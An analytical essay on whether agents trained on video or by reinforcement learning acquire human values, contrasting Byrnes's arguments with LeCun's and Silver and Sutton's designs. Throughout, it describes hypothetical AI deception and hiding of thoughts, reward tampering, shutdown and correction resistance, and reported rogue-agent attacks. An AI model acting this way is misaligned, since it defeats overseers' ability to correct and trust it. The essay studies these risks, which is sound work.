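Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, disagrees, at least about language models. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, he granted that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it. But he found it more plausible that alignment generalises much as one would expect from a person, as many other properties of machine-learning models do. Byrnes accepts something close to this for today's chatbots, because they copy their good behaviour from people, whose kindness is usually sincere. This reasoning does not apply to a system that learned its behaviour in some other way.

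### Which steps apply to a planner with a fixed goal

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm system that plans towards a goal image, doesn't use RL, but much of the argument applies to it. Its competence comes from search, and its video training improved its predictions without affecting which goals it pursues.

Liron gave Byrnes an example of the danger in plain search, taken from slides by Jaan Tallinn. A robot on a grid has to push boxes to a finish line, and a person nearby holds a remote control with a stop button. The robot has no learned personality and does no reinforcement learning. It searches for the sequence of moves with the highest score. Running the person over would raise its score, because nobody could then stop it before the finish. Byrnes agreed that this is the problem. The danger arises only if the planner has a model of the person and the button and can choose to run the person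 over. V-JEPA 2-AC considers only movements of a gripper towards one picture at a time, so it has little scope for such plans. Better world models and longer plans would widen that scope, even with the same planning rule.

Other parts of the argument apply only to agents trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Byrnes worries that an agent punished for lying will learn that getting caught is bad. This could only happen if training punished only the lies that overseers noticed. He also worries that the critic might come to value something its designers never intended, since it learns an approximation of the reward and has to apply it to new situations. A planner given a new goal picture for each task has no such training history. It might still deceive someone if deception scored well, but it would have no trained habit of doing so.

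A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested using this difference by training an agent with RL, discarding the part that chooses actions, and pairing its world model with a conventional planner. Developers could also run any policy inside the world model to check whether it would do harm. Byrnes objected that a world model might contain ten million unlabelled concepts joined by a billion connections, and nobody would know how to tell from these whether a plan kills anyone. He also doubted that a world model with no RL attached can do much of value. Goal pictures partly avoid the labelling problem, but only for goals a camera can capture. A photograph can't show, for example, that a patient agreed to be moved.

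An agent trained on little text can still learn by imitation. NitroGen copies the actions of people playing video games, so by Byrnes's account it should pick up some of their habits. Dreamer 4 also copies players and uses RL, but with a penalty for drifting away from their behaviour. Byrnes accepts mild RL of this kind for language models, where it mostly selects among behaviours they already have. He doesn't think it would work for brain-like AGI, because there RL has to build all the behaviour from scratch and a penalty would keep the agent incompetent. His warning therefore applies more to agents that have to find their own behaviour than to video-trained agents in general.

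### Are imitation and search the only options?

Several readers asked how Byrnes knows there isn't another way to explain impressive behaviour. He conceded that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. He said that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a reasonable guess about the state of research, but it doesn't rule out a method nobody has thought of.

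One commenter proposed having a good-natured model think for a long time, write down its best work and train on it. Byrnes expects the mistakes to accumulate, because a model trained on its own errors becomes more confident in them and builds on them in the next round. After enough rounds, it is stupider than when it started. Another commenter pointed out that people constantly learn from things that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. But surprise mainly corrects beliefs, and an agent with better beliefs still needs some way to choose what to do.

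The division between copying people and pursuing an objective is fairly convincing as an account of how an agent chooses its actions. An agent can still use both methods, and Byrnes describes today's chatbots as imitators with a little reinforcement learning on top. For an agent that has read little, the argument requires only that its objective matters more as less of its behaviour comes from copying people.

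### Does ruthlessness follow?

An agent that doesn't imitate anyone has to get its values from its objective. Byrnes's conclusion that such an agent will be ruthless also depends on a claim about what strong search does to objectives. He calls RL and planning algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they search for whatever maximises the objective by any available means, so even a mild objective becomes extreme. For example, "It's good if the human is happy" turns into maximising the probability that the human is happy, which might mean drugging them by force.

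Byrnes's evidence comes from the experience of people who built such systems before language models became dominant. In 2020, DeepMind collected examples of programs that exploited loopholes in their reward functions, and one program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Byrnes doesn't object to using algorithms like these to play chess or design chips. The examples show that optimisers will exploit a badly written reward function, but they don't show an agent scheming against people, because none of these programs understood people well enough to try.

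One reader objected that a planner maximises an internal score rather than anything in the world directly, and that this score might depend on learned concepts such as promise-keeping or prudence. Observation might then provide the concepts that an objective uses, though it wouldn't create the wish to act on them. The reader also warned that a powerful search may find plans that score highly for promise-keeping without any promise being kept, by exploiting errors in the score.

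In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes concedes that an advanced AI could care about how things happen as well as how they turn out. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend has this kind of preference and may use all their intelligence to satisfy it. An AI that wanted a certain person to end up with power might lock them up somewhere safe, seize power itself and hand it over later. One that wanted the person to stay in power throughout would presumably let them correct it. Both AIs could be equally good at planning, so skill at planning doesn't imply ruthlessness. The danger comes from combining that skill with the rewards that engineers currently know how to write. Byrnes says his prediction holds only until someone invents better techniques.

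Another commenter thought training might favour honest agents even without new techniques, because someone who only pretended to care about their friends would have to keep two stories straight and would eventually slip up. An AI would find this harder still, because its developers can watch everything it does and look inside it. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories straight is easy, and that people do it whenever they discuss a television show's plot and then its actors. He thinks lying tires people mainly because they have consciences. He also argued that a scheming agent can copy whatever an honest one does to earn reward, so training at best favours neither. He admitted that he was assuming nobody could read the AI's thoughts. Even if developers could, he fears that training the AI against what they found would teach it to hide its thoughts.

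Byrnes expects every superintelligence to be a ruthless consequentialist, but if training is at best neutral, his argument better supports a weaker conclusion, that concern for people wouldn't appear on its own. An agent without that concern might still be harmless if its goals were modest, its abilities limited or its tasks short. But a capable agent with an open-ended goal could do as much damage through indifference as through malice.

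### People had values before writing

People looked after their friends and upheld norms for tens of thousands of years before anyone could write. They also planned, learned from reward and built civilisations, so they are consequentialists by Byrnes's definition. Several commenters saw them as a counterexample to the link between consequentialism and ruthlessness, since most people aren't ruthless.

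Byrnes regards human compassion and norm-following as an exception that evolution had to engineer. The brain has a reward function too, located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which makes food good when a person is hungry and makes pain bad. He thinks it also makes people want to help their friends, impress those they admire and follow norms. He estimates that the genome builds in these social motives with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are. Finding out is the main aim of his research, which feeds into proposals to build similar rewards for AI.

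Byrnes offered a thought experiment to a commenter who believed that incentives mostly keep people kind. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard. Nobody will ever know what she does. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or comfort her. Byrnes predicted that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort their daughter. The commenter agreed about parents but replied that many grown-up children don't look after their parents, and that concern for others is often too weak to compete with other motives. Byrnes accepted that people who aren't ruthless can still be callous, especially towards enemies.

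On his account, these drives also explain human imitation. A child who sees someone take an apple from a cupboard may go to the same cupboard because the child already wanted an apple. A child who admires a skateboarder may want to skateboard because the skateboarder does, and may avoid it if someone they despise takes it up. In both cases, the copying depends on a motive the child already has.

A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* suggested instead that children absorb much of their kindness from the culture around them, without any reward. If so, an agent watching enough human life might absorb it too. Byrnes answered that people can't absorb kindness as an unquestioned assumption, because in every culture they know they could be cruel instead. The reader largely conceded but still thought early experience might shape the drives themselves. Byrnes isn't certain either. He wrote that, for all he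 knows, raising a kind person may also require a human body and a human community, which would be hard to provide for an AI.

Psychopaths may be the best evidence that an agent can understand people without sharing their aims. They grow up in the same families and schools as everyone else and hear the same stories, and they can understand people well enough to manipulate them. Exposure to human life, in speech or on film, evidently doesn't guarantee concern for others. People can still acquire values without written text, but their example doesn't settle whether an agent could get values from anything other than a designed reward.

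### Could imitation carry over human goals?

The commenters' strongest reply is that Byrnes wrongly treats imitation and the pursuit of goals as opposed. People pursue goals without being ruthless, so a model that imitated them well enough would learn to pursue goals with the same scruples. Further RL might then strengthen a decent character that plans, instead of replacing it with an optimiser that has no scruples. On this view, a model could learn the effects of the brain's social drives from enough examples of people working towards things over months and years, even though nobody can write those drives down.

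Byrnes replied that language models copy what people know better than they copy how people learn. Suppose a thousand people spent a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, and kept diaries. A model trained on the diaries would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but it wouldn't learn the general process of making sense of something new well enough to invent a new field. One commenter suggested that competent people who could remember only an hour at a time might still invent things by leaving each other good notes. Byrnes doubts that such people could have invented linear algebra, because getting used to the ideas well enough to build on them takes more than an hour.

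His main example is a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. Humanity went from the Stone Age to the modern economy without training data from outside, and he asks whether the models would make comparable progress. They would have to keep changing their own weights, and they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. If they kept whatever worked, they would be selecting ideas by an objective, and over the centuries its influence would far outweigh what they had learned from people.

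Another commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could prevent this by repeating character training as the models learned. People interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes doubts that a few rounds of this training could counteract an objective that shapes everything else, but neither could point to a working example. Byrnes doesn't believe language models can do this sort of open-ended learning. He told Liron that if he had made a prediction, he would probably have been surprised by how much they could already do in early 2026. If he is wrong about their limits, the reply based on imitation becomes more plausible, though he would then expect the extra ability to come from RL.

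The reply gives little reassurance about an agent that never imitated anyone. Asked what would make him reconsider, Byrnes said he would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only RL from random starting weights and got a result that wasn't psychopathic. The Cosmos Institute's essay says a similar result would be evidence against its own, much more hopeful view. Optimists and pessimists therefore largely agree about an agent that learned nothing from people, but disagree about what language models will become. Neither argument settles what to expect from an agent that has watched people for a million hours and copied some of what they did.

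## The case for building values in through objectives, constraints and feedback from the world

An agent that does not learn by imitating people has only its objective to make it behave well. Several researchers who want to build such agents accept this and think people can write a good enough objective. Yann LeCun would fix much of it in advance and add guardrails. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, would let it change as users react. Byrnes hopes to reproduce in agents the social drives behind human kindness. If any of them is right, an agent could behave well without learning values from text.

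Someone might tell a household robot to clear the table while one person is still eating. Most adults would know without being told to take the empty dishes and leave the diner's plate, fork and glass until she had finished. A robot trained without text would have to get the same behaviour from its objective.

### LeCun's cost and its guardrails

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent made of several modules. One estimates the current state of the world from the sensors, a world model predicts future states, and an actor proposes actions. A cost module turns each state into a single number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, and the agent acts to keep that number low. The cost has two parts:

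$$C(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

Here $s$ is a state of the world. The $IC_i$ are intrinsic costs, which engineers hard-wire and learning never changes. For a robot they might register a violent knock, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests social ones that would make the agent find praise pleasant and human pain unpleasant. The $TC_j$ make up the critic, which learns from experience to predict the intrinsic costs that will follow from a state, so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. The weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ set how much each term counts, and another module, the configurator, changes them to suit the task.

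To choose what to do, the agent solves

$$\min_{a[0],\dots,a[T-1]} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t]) \quad \text{where} \quad s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t]).$$

The $a[t]$ are the actions the agent is considering, $T$ is how many steps ahead it looks, and Pred is the world model. The agent carries out the first one or two actions of the lowest-cost sequence, observes the result and plans again. The V-JEPA 2 robot planner works in much the same way, and its cost consists entirely of the distance to a goal image.

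LeCun argues that an agent's behaviour follows from its cost, so whoever designs the cost controls what kind of agent it is. He thinks an objective is easier to write than a complete behaviour, and more robust, because the agent can find another way to satisfy it when conditions change. He insists that neither learning nor outside interference be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* includes violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the intrinsic costs. In a Paris talk from his time at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said he wanted systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning", the method he says developers use to make language models safe.

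He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models. On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails". The natural way to write that is as a set of conditions,

$$G_m(s[t]) \le 0 \quad \text{for every guardrail } m \text{ and every step } t,$$

where $G_m$ is positive whenever a predicted state breaks guardrail $m$. A planner would throw out any plan that broke one, however cheap it was otherwise. The website gives no example of a guardrail and doesn't say who would write them.

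### Clearing the table with a written cost

Suppose there are eight things on the table and the diner is using three of them. The engineers give the robot a penalty of 1 for each item still on the table in each minute it looks ahead. The robot can clear everything almost immediately, but the diner will keep eating for another half an hour. The engineers then notice that the robot would take things people are using, so they add a one-off penalty of 5 for each item it takes this way. The invented figures below show the total penalty for three plans.

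| Plan | No charge for disturbing the diner, looking 4 minutes ahead | With the charge, looking 4 minutes ahead | With the charge, looking 10 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take everything | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Take the five unused items | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| Wait | 32 | 32 | 80 |

If a table-clearing robot's objective has no term for the diner, the robot takes the plate she is eating from. Its world model may predict her protest perfectly, but the objective doesn't penalize it. With a penalty for rudeness added, the robot leaves her plate alone if it plans four minutes ahead. Planning ten minutes ahead makes its behavior worse in this case, and it takes the plate, because the penalty for leaving three items out for ten minutes is larger than the penalty for one rude act.

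An engineer could fix this by penalizing the robot for every minute the diner goes without her plate. Taking everything would then carry a penalty of 15 a minute, compared with 3 for leaving her things where they are, however far ahead the robot plans. A constraint against removing anything in use would also work, and nobody would have to balance it against the other terms. But it would stop the robot from taking the plate away if a piece of glass fell into the food.

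Both repairs depend on knowing which items are in use. Force sensors and battery gauges cannot distinguish a diner who has put her fork down to talk from one who has finished. A video model's internal features may carry this information, and engineers could train a small classifier to detect it, but only after people had labelled clips of diners. The cost function would then include human judgements about meals. LeCun's list of ways to specify behaviour includes watching experts and inferring the objective they seem to be pursuing, which would produce a new term for the critic. A robot could learn when to clear plates by watching waiters, and other researchers already learn rewards from videos of people in a similar way. LeCun's scheme can work without human text, but the terms that concern people will often come from human data.

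The adjustable weights are another weak point. LeCun wants to attach a cost to handling dangerous tools, which is sensible, but a robot sometimes has to carry steak knives to the sink, so the configurator must be able to lower that cost. It could lower the cost of upsetting a diner in the same way. An intrinsic cost that learning can't alter gives little protection if a learned module sets its weight.

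Searching through the world model is slow, so LeCun also proposes training a faster policy to reproduce the planner's choices and act directly on what the robot sees, without planning. That policy doesn't compute the cost when it acts. It will take account of the diner only as far as the planner's examples included diners, so a robot that practised in empty dining rooms would have learned only to clear tables.

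### Byrnes on what the cost leaves out

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts that the architecture could lead to a kind and controllable AI. He objects that LeCun never says what code to put in the intrinsic cost, and that LeCun's hints about it are misguided.

Some of the suggested drives would set a capable agent against the people in charge of it. A robot that minimises hunger, in the form of a low battery, has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. It might charm its owners or find a socket it can reach without permission. Avoiding pain and satisfying curiosity create similar incentives. Byrnes thinks deleting these drives wouldn't help much, because curiosity may be essential for learning and because almost any lasting goal, even designing a better solar cell, gives an agent reasons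 to stay switched on and gather resources. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. He also doesn't think kind treatment would be enough, since an agent with only those three drives would cooperate only as long as doing so served them.

The social drives are supposed to supply a lasting motive for kindness, but LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. In his version, workers look at frames from the robot's camera and rate them from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are happy, whether it has company, whether someone is praising it and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the scores, and the engineers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes points out that a scene of people strapped to beds with heroin drips, thanking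 the machine for keeping them supplied, could score very well on all five questions.

He also identifies two places where such a system has to judge situations unlike any it has seen. The frozen network has to score scenes that its raters never saw, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans that nobody has tried. In both cases, the agent's own search makes the errors worse. For example, it might discover that adding a certain texture to films of happy people greatly raises the network's score, and then want to watch those films all day. If the critic wrongly rates one strange plan in a million as excellent, a planner that compares a million plans will tend to pick that one.

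These failures would be less dramatic at the dinner table. If the robot is penalized for each frown its camera detects, the plan with the lowest penalty may be to reach for the plate from behind the diner. Byrnes admits that he is filling gaps and that LeCun may have meant something else. The argument is much stronger for an agent that can invent new technology than for an arm that can only move dishes, because the arm has fewer strange plans.

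A position paper can arguably leave details for later, as LeCun's does for all its modules. Byrnes replies that if a bioengineer proposed creating an intelligent new species and covered whether it would care about humans in a few sentence fragments, people would want that settled before the work continued. His objection seems right for an agent with broad powers. It is less convincing for the uses AMI Labs has in mind, such as industrial process control and wearable devices, where engineers can write down most of the hazards and the machine can do little beyond its job.

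### What people can check

The best reply on LeCun's behalf is that people can inspect a written objective before the robot enters anyone's house. In the table-clearing example, a few sums showed that the one-off penalty would fail with a longer planning horizon, and changing one line fixed it. A safety inspector could ask for the line about diners and test it. Researchers have found persona features in language models, but nobody can find the equivalent line in one. Teaching the robot to fold laundry also wouldn't change a hard-wired cost, whereas training language models on insecure code did change their conduct.

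The advantage of a written objective depends on what computes each of its terms. Anyone can check a limit on grip force, because it consists of one number and one sensor. A term for the diner's distress is likely to be a neural network that learned from human ratings, and its weights are no easier to read than a language model's. People can still see that distress is one of the terms, which helps a little, but they can't tell from the weights what the network scores as distress. Engineers could instead write "don't upset anyone at the table" in English and have a language model check each plan against it, but the agent would then rely again on what a language model learned from text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects badly specified rewards to become a serious problem again because engineers write reward functions in code and not in natural language. The advantage of a written objective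 is therefore greatest for physical hazards and smallest for the considerate behaviour that language models seem to pick up from human writing.

In his public statements in 2026, LeCun has said more about why he isn't worried than about what the guardrails would contain. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. That is a good reason to build better sandboxes, but it is less reassuring about agents that minimise a cost, since the robot that snatches a plate from a diner is also doing exactly what its engineers asked.

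LeCun's separate reason for discounting the danger is that he considers language models too limited to cause a catastrophe. He said so in a September lecture covered by Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026), where he presented his own architecture as a better path to machines that understand the world. Brown University (2026) quotes him explaining that a model that predicts the results of actions can be used for planning. At a conference in June, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he hoped the approach would produce "considerably more intelligent systems", perhaps reaching human intelligence. If he is right, the limits of language models are no reassurance about the systems he is building, and what their cost function contains matters a great deal.

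In his June remarks, LeCun opposed blocking open models in the name of safety and said he wants a free foundation model that anybody can adapt to their own language, culture and "value system". He was talking about assistants, and there are good arguments for such diversity. But applying the same openness to planning agents creates another difficulty, because anyone with a complete copy of an agent could presumably edit its intrinsic cost, which his 2022 design requires to be closed to outside modification. He may intend to release the world model and keep the cost module locked in certain products, but the sources don't cover this.

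### Rewards that change with the user's reactions

Silver and Sutton are more open to revising the objective. Their preprint chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) predicts that agents will reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from their own experience, and discusses where rewards should come from if not from human data. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, reproduces their answer before criticising it. Agents can measure many things in the world, such as profits, exam results, energy consumption and health. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent pursuing only one of these would be hard to steer towards whatever its user wants. They therefore propose a neural network that observes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and computes a reward suited to the user's goal. The reward might combine heart rate,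 sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for someone learning Spanish.

The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, which one could write as

$$\max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(g_t)\Big].$$

Here $g_t$ is the measurements at time $t$, $r_\phi$ is the reward network with weights $\phi$, $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that earns the most reward from that network, and $U$ is how satisfied the user is with the policy's behaviour. The agent learns a great deal by itself from measurements on the inner level, while a small amount of human feedback on the outer level determines which measurements matter.

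In a podcast interview, Silver applied the idea to the paperclip problem. He said an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress as the paperclips began to pile up, and would change what it was optimising. He added that an enormous amount of research was still necessary.

This approach handles the missing diner better than a fixed penalty does, because nobody has to foresee the problem. On the first evening, the reward counts only dishes left on the table and minutes spent, so the robot takes the plate. The householder complains, and the reward network starts to penalise taking things from people who are holding forks. But the network can only use the inputs it has. If these are just the number of dishes and the time since the meal began, the best it can do is wait forty minutes, and slow eaters will still lose their plates. The feedback can also leave people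 out, since a guest who is too polite to object contributes nothing to $U$, and neither does a child whom nobody asks.

Byrnes argues that a capable agent would exploit the measurements that determine its reward. A robot rewarded for the user's steps could move the step counter from the user's wrist to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and stop anyone from switching the robot off. An agent given five years to improve someone's Spanish could copy itself and have the copies steal money to hire tutors or bribe the examiner. Including the user's approval in the reward gives the agent an incentive to extract that approval. Silver's distress signals have the same problem, because an agent can reduce them by changing the people who send them.

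He doesn't think the outer level fixes the scheme. He pictures the user pressing a "good" or a "bad" button while a small learning algorithm sets the weights on a hundred measurements. If every setting makes a sufficiently powerful agent dangerous, a clever way of choosing among the settings doesn't help. He calls this space of rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". His conclusion depends on the premise that every setting is dangerous, which he supports with examples and a challenge to write down a reward he can't break, but doesn't prove. Neither Silver and Sutton nor LeCun has met that challenge in these pieces, though.

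A further objection is that an adaptive reward only works if the agent lets people change it, and the agent may resist if its critic, or learned judgement, no longer matches the reward. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned judgement, even though the brain's reward system would rate the drug highly. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward to fit their present aims. This is admirable in a person, but an agent that did the same might block the user's next correction to protect its existing goals.

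For a table-clearing robot, none of this is likely to matter. Byrnes agrees that today's method of watching an agent, switching it off, correcting the reward and trying again has worked well. For example, when a boat-racing program collected points by circling while on fire, its programmers could fix the problem by adding waypoints to the reward. He expects the method to fail suddenly, when an agent can foresee the correction and hide its intentions until the programmers can't stop it. Rewarding only short-term results might prevent this, and researchers at DeepMind have explored a method along those lines, called MONA. Byrnes thinks it would give up the long-term planning that made experience-based agents attractive.

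One reader wondered whether developers would have to solve reward exploitation anyway to make agents extremely capable, so the tools would exist by the time anybody needed them. Byrnes replied that chatbots' cheating in 2025 came from a minor fault that the companies would soon correct without new ideas, and that the fix would tell us little about agents trained with far more reinforcement learning. The break-ins of summer 2026, apparently aimed at a test's scoring, suggest that the fault was harder to correct than he expected. They also weaken the reader's hope, since those agents were very capable and still had the problem.

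### Rewards modelled on social drives

Byrnes is trying to write a reward function that does for an AI what he thinks inborn social drives do for people. LeCun's list of intrinsic costs includes nearly the same ingredients. Both think the behaviour has to come from something like an innate drive. But Byrnes has spent years trying to work out what the code would be, and in the 2025 post he wrote, "I don't have an answer yet."

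The reward functions that engineers write usually respond to what an agent does and what happens as a result. Byrnes thinks the human reward function belongs to a poorly understood type that he calls "non-behaviorist", in which the reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. If engineers penalise only the diner's frowns, the robot may take her bread while she is looking out of the window. If the reward also depended on the robot's thoughts, merely considering a plan that would upset her could count against that plan, whether or not she noticed.

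If this worked, nobody would need to write a term in the objective for plates, or for a grandfather asleep at the table with a glass in his hand. The robot would care about the people and work out the rest from what it knew about them. But the designers would have to specify how to recognise, inside a learned world model, that a thought concerns someone else's feelings, as well as whose feelings count and how strongly. If they included the wish for approval but left out concern for others, the robot might clear the table quickly to please its owner and ignore the guest. With concern but no attachment to norms, it would leave the guest's plate alone but reach across her for the salt.

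Recognising the right thoughts may be the hardest part, because Byrnes's objection about unlabelled concepts in a world model also applies to his own scheme. He is optimistic because the human brain somehow manages it, although nobody is born with a labelled concept of another person's disappointment. He thinks a solution probably exists, but writes that people should stay open to the possibility that it doesn't, or that nobody could put it into practice.

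The result would also be difficult to check. Engineers might be able to read all of such a reward function, but the agent's motives would depend on what it learned under that reward. People with ordinary social drives are sometimes generous and sometimes selfish, and Byrnes expects an AI with a mixture of drives to be similarly torn. A working social drive would cover far more situations than a guardrail on grip force, but it would be much harder to inspect.

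This scheme takes nothing from human writing, but it copies a mechanism from human brains, and that mechanism needs experience of people to work on. A robot that cared how the diner felt would still have to learn that people mind losing their plates, which it could do from films of family dinners, for example.

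## When predicting people becomes acting like them

A robot trained on videos of thousands of family dinners can probably predict that a diner will protest if someone takes her plate before she has finished. Most people in those videos wait until she has. Whether the robot also waits depends on how its designers turn its predictions into movements. Byrnes's division between systems that imitate and systems that search for ways to get results is based on this design choice, but designers have more than those two options.

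### In text, the prediction is already an action

To make a language model write, software draws the next token from the model's prediction $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens so far, adds it to the text and repeats. As a policy, this is

$$\pi(a_t \mid x_{<t}) = p_\theta(x_t = a_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The left side is a rule for acting, and the right side is a prediction about what a writer did. The prediction can serve directly as the rule because the model emits the same tokens it reads. If 70% of people on a forum answer a thank-you with "you're welcome", an accurate model replying there will give that answer 70% of the time. It doesn't need to be rewarded for politeness or want to be polite to do this.

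When a language model sees during pretraining that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to output "a" itself. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and he thinks nothing similar happens in a brain. Someone watching another person predicts sights and sounds but acts by sending commands to muscles, and has no straightforward way to convert one into the other. Byrnes also connects this mechanism to the word "hallucination". When a pretrained model invents a book title, it is producing what it expects to see, which is closer to a hallucination than to a lie.

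Text is an unusual record of behavior because the text itself is the writer's action. As OpenAI explained when announcing Video PreTraining, the "action labels" in language are the next words. A film of a cook shows what her hands did but not the motor commands that moved them. Even text leaves out some of the writer's conduct, such as an angry reply she deleted, though people do write about holding back such replies.

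Byrnes also cautions that much of the training data is fiction or raw data, so a model copies what people write, which differs from how they behave. He adds that a model may not generalise to new situations as a person would, and gives the example of the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

### In video, it is a picture of someone else

A video predictor learns $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t})$, where $o$ is a frame or an abstract representation of one, but a robot has to choose motor commands $a_t$. Sampling from the predictor might produce a picture of a cook's hand reaching for the tap, but the picture wouldn't specify how to move the robot's elbow. Even if someone had recorded the cook's muscle signals, they wouldn't work for an arm with different joints. The camera may also be across the kitchen, so that the cook is one of several moving objects in the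 frame.

Engineers can instead pair a world model, $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$, with a planner and a cost function, as LeCun proposes. People are then part of the observations $o$, and the model's predictions about them change the plan only if they change the cost. A robot built this way models people without imitating them, though it could still look polite. If a diner's protest would delay clearing the table, the lowest-cost plan may be to wait. The same robot would take the plate from a grandfather who had fallen asleep over his dinner, because he wouldn't protest.

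The same neural network could predict people in one product and copy them in another. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a design called Unified World Models, in which one transformer can serve as a policy, a predictor of consequences, an inverse dynamics model or a video generator. Designers switch between these uses by separately controlling how much noise they mix into the video and the actions. It therefore matters which use they choose and whose actions the training data contains.

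### Video PreTraining: guessing the keys and copying them

One way to go from predicting people to acting like them is to infer the actions of the person in a video and train a policy on those actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI for Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Their agent uses a mouse and keyboard as a human player would, acting 20 times a second. This interface makes reinforcement learning from scratch very hard. Cutting one log from a tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and an agent that attacks at random half the time would do this once in about $10^{18}$ tries.

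The team hired people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. The team then trained an inverse dynamics model, $p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$, on 1,962 hours of these recordings to guess the action at time $t$ from the whole clip, including later frames. On recordings it had not seen, it got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Seeing later frames makes this much easier than playing. For example, if an item has moved from one slot to another, the player must have dragged it. A policy has to work out from past frames alone what the player intends to do. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings.

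Searching the web gave the team roughly 270,000 hours of Minecraft video, a figure that people sometimes quote as the training set. After removing clips with logos or the player's face on screen, and clips from other game modes, they kept about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled these, and a policy with half a billion weights learned to reproduce the labels by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T).$$

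This is the language model's objective with key presses in place of words. Once video has action labels, it allows output-space imitation, as text does.

Without any reward, the policy chopped trees, sawed planks and occasionally built a crafting table, at 0.19 per hour compared with 5.44 for the hired players. It also hunted animals, swam, and looked for villages where it could take rare items from chests. It took from chests because players do, and this is an ordinary part of the game, so it isn't evidence of a tendency to steal. If players left the chests alone, the policy would presumably have copied that just as readily.

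The policy did not copy players exactly, though. Players do nothing in 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting or have stepped away, but early versions of the policy often did nothing over 95% of the time. The team therefore deleted idle frames from the training data. This makes sense for a game, but holding back often looks like doing nothing, and a robot could learn to wait for a slow eater from the moments this filter removes. The NVIDIA team behind DreamZero also filtered out idle actions.

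Baker and colleagues then used RL to train the agent to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of play. They rewarded each item on the way, from an eighth of a point for a log to eight points for the pickaxe, over about 1.3 million episodes. An agent that began from random weights got almost no reward. An agent that began from the copied policy learned to make furnaces but never learned to smelt iron. An agent that began from a version that had also copied videos of the early game made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal did these things in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes.

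The last run depended on a penalty for moving away from the copied policy. The team added

$$\rho \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{copied}}, \pi_\theta)$$

to the quantity that training minimises. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a run without this term, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The likely reason is that RL overwrote abilities such as making a pickaxe before the agent reached the point where they would have earned anything.

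Baker and colleagues started the penalty's weight $\rho$ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every iteration, so it halved about every 1,400 iterations. They let it fade because a high fixed weight stopped the agent from pursuing the reward, while a low one failed to protect its skills. They wanted the agent to be able to eventually maximise the reward, however far this took it from human play. The penalty was meant to protect skills, and habits survived only as long as it happened to cover them too.

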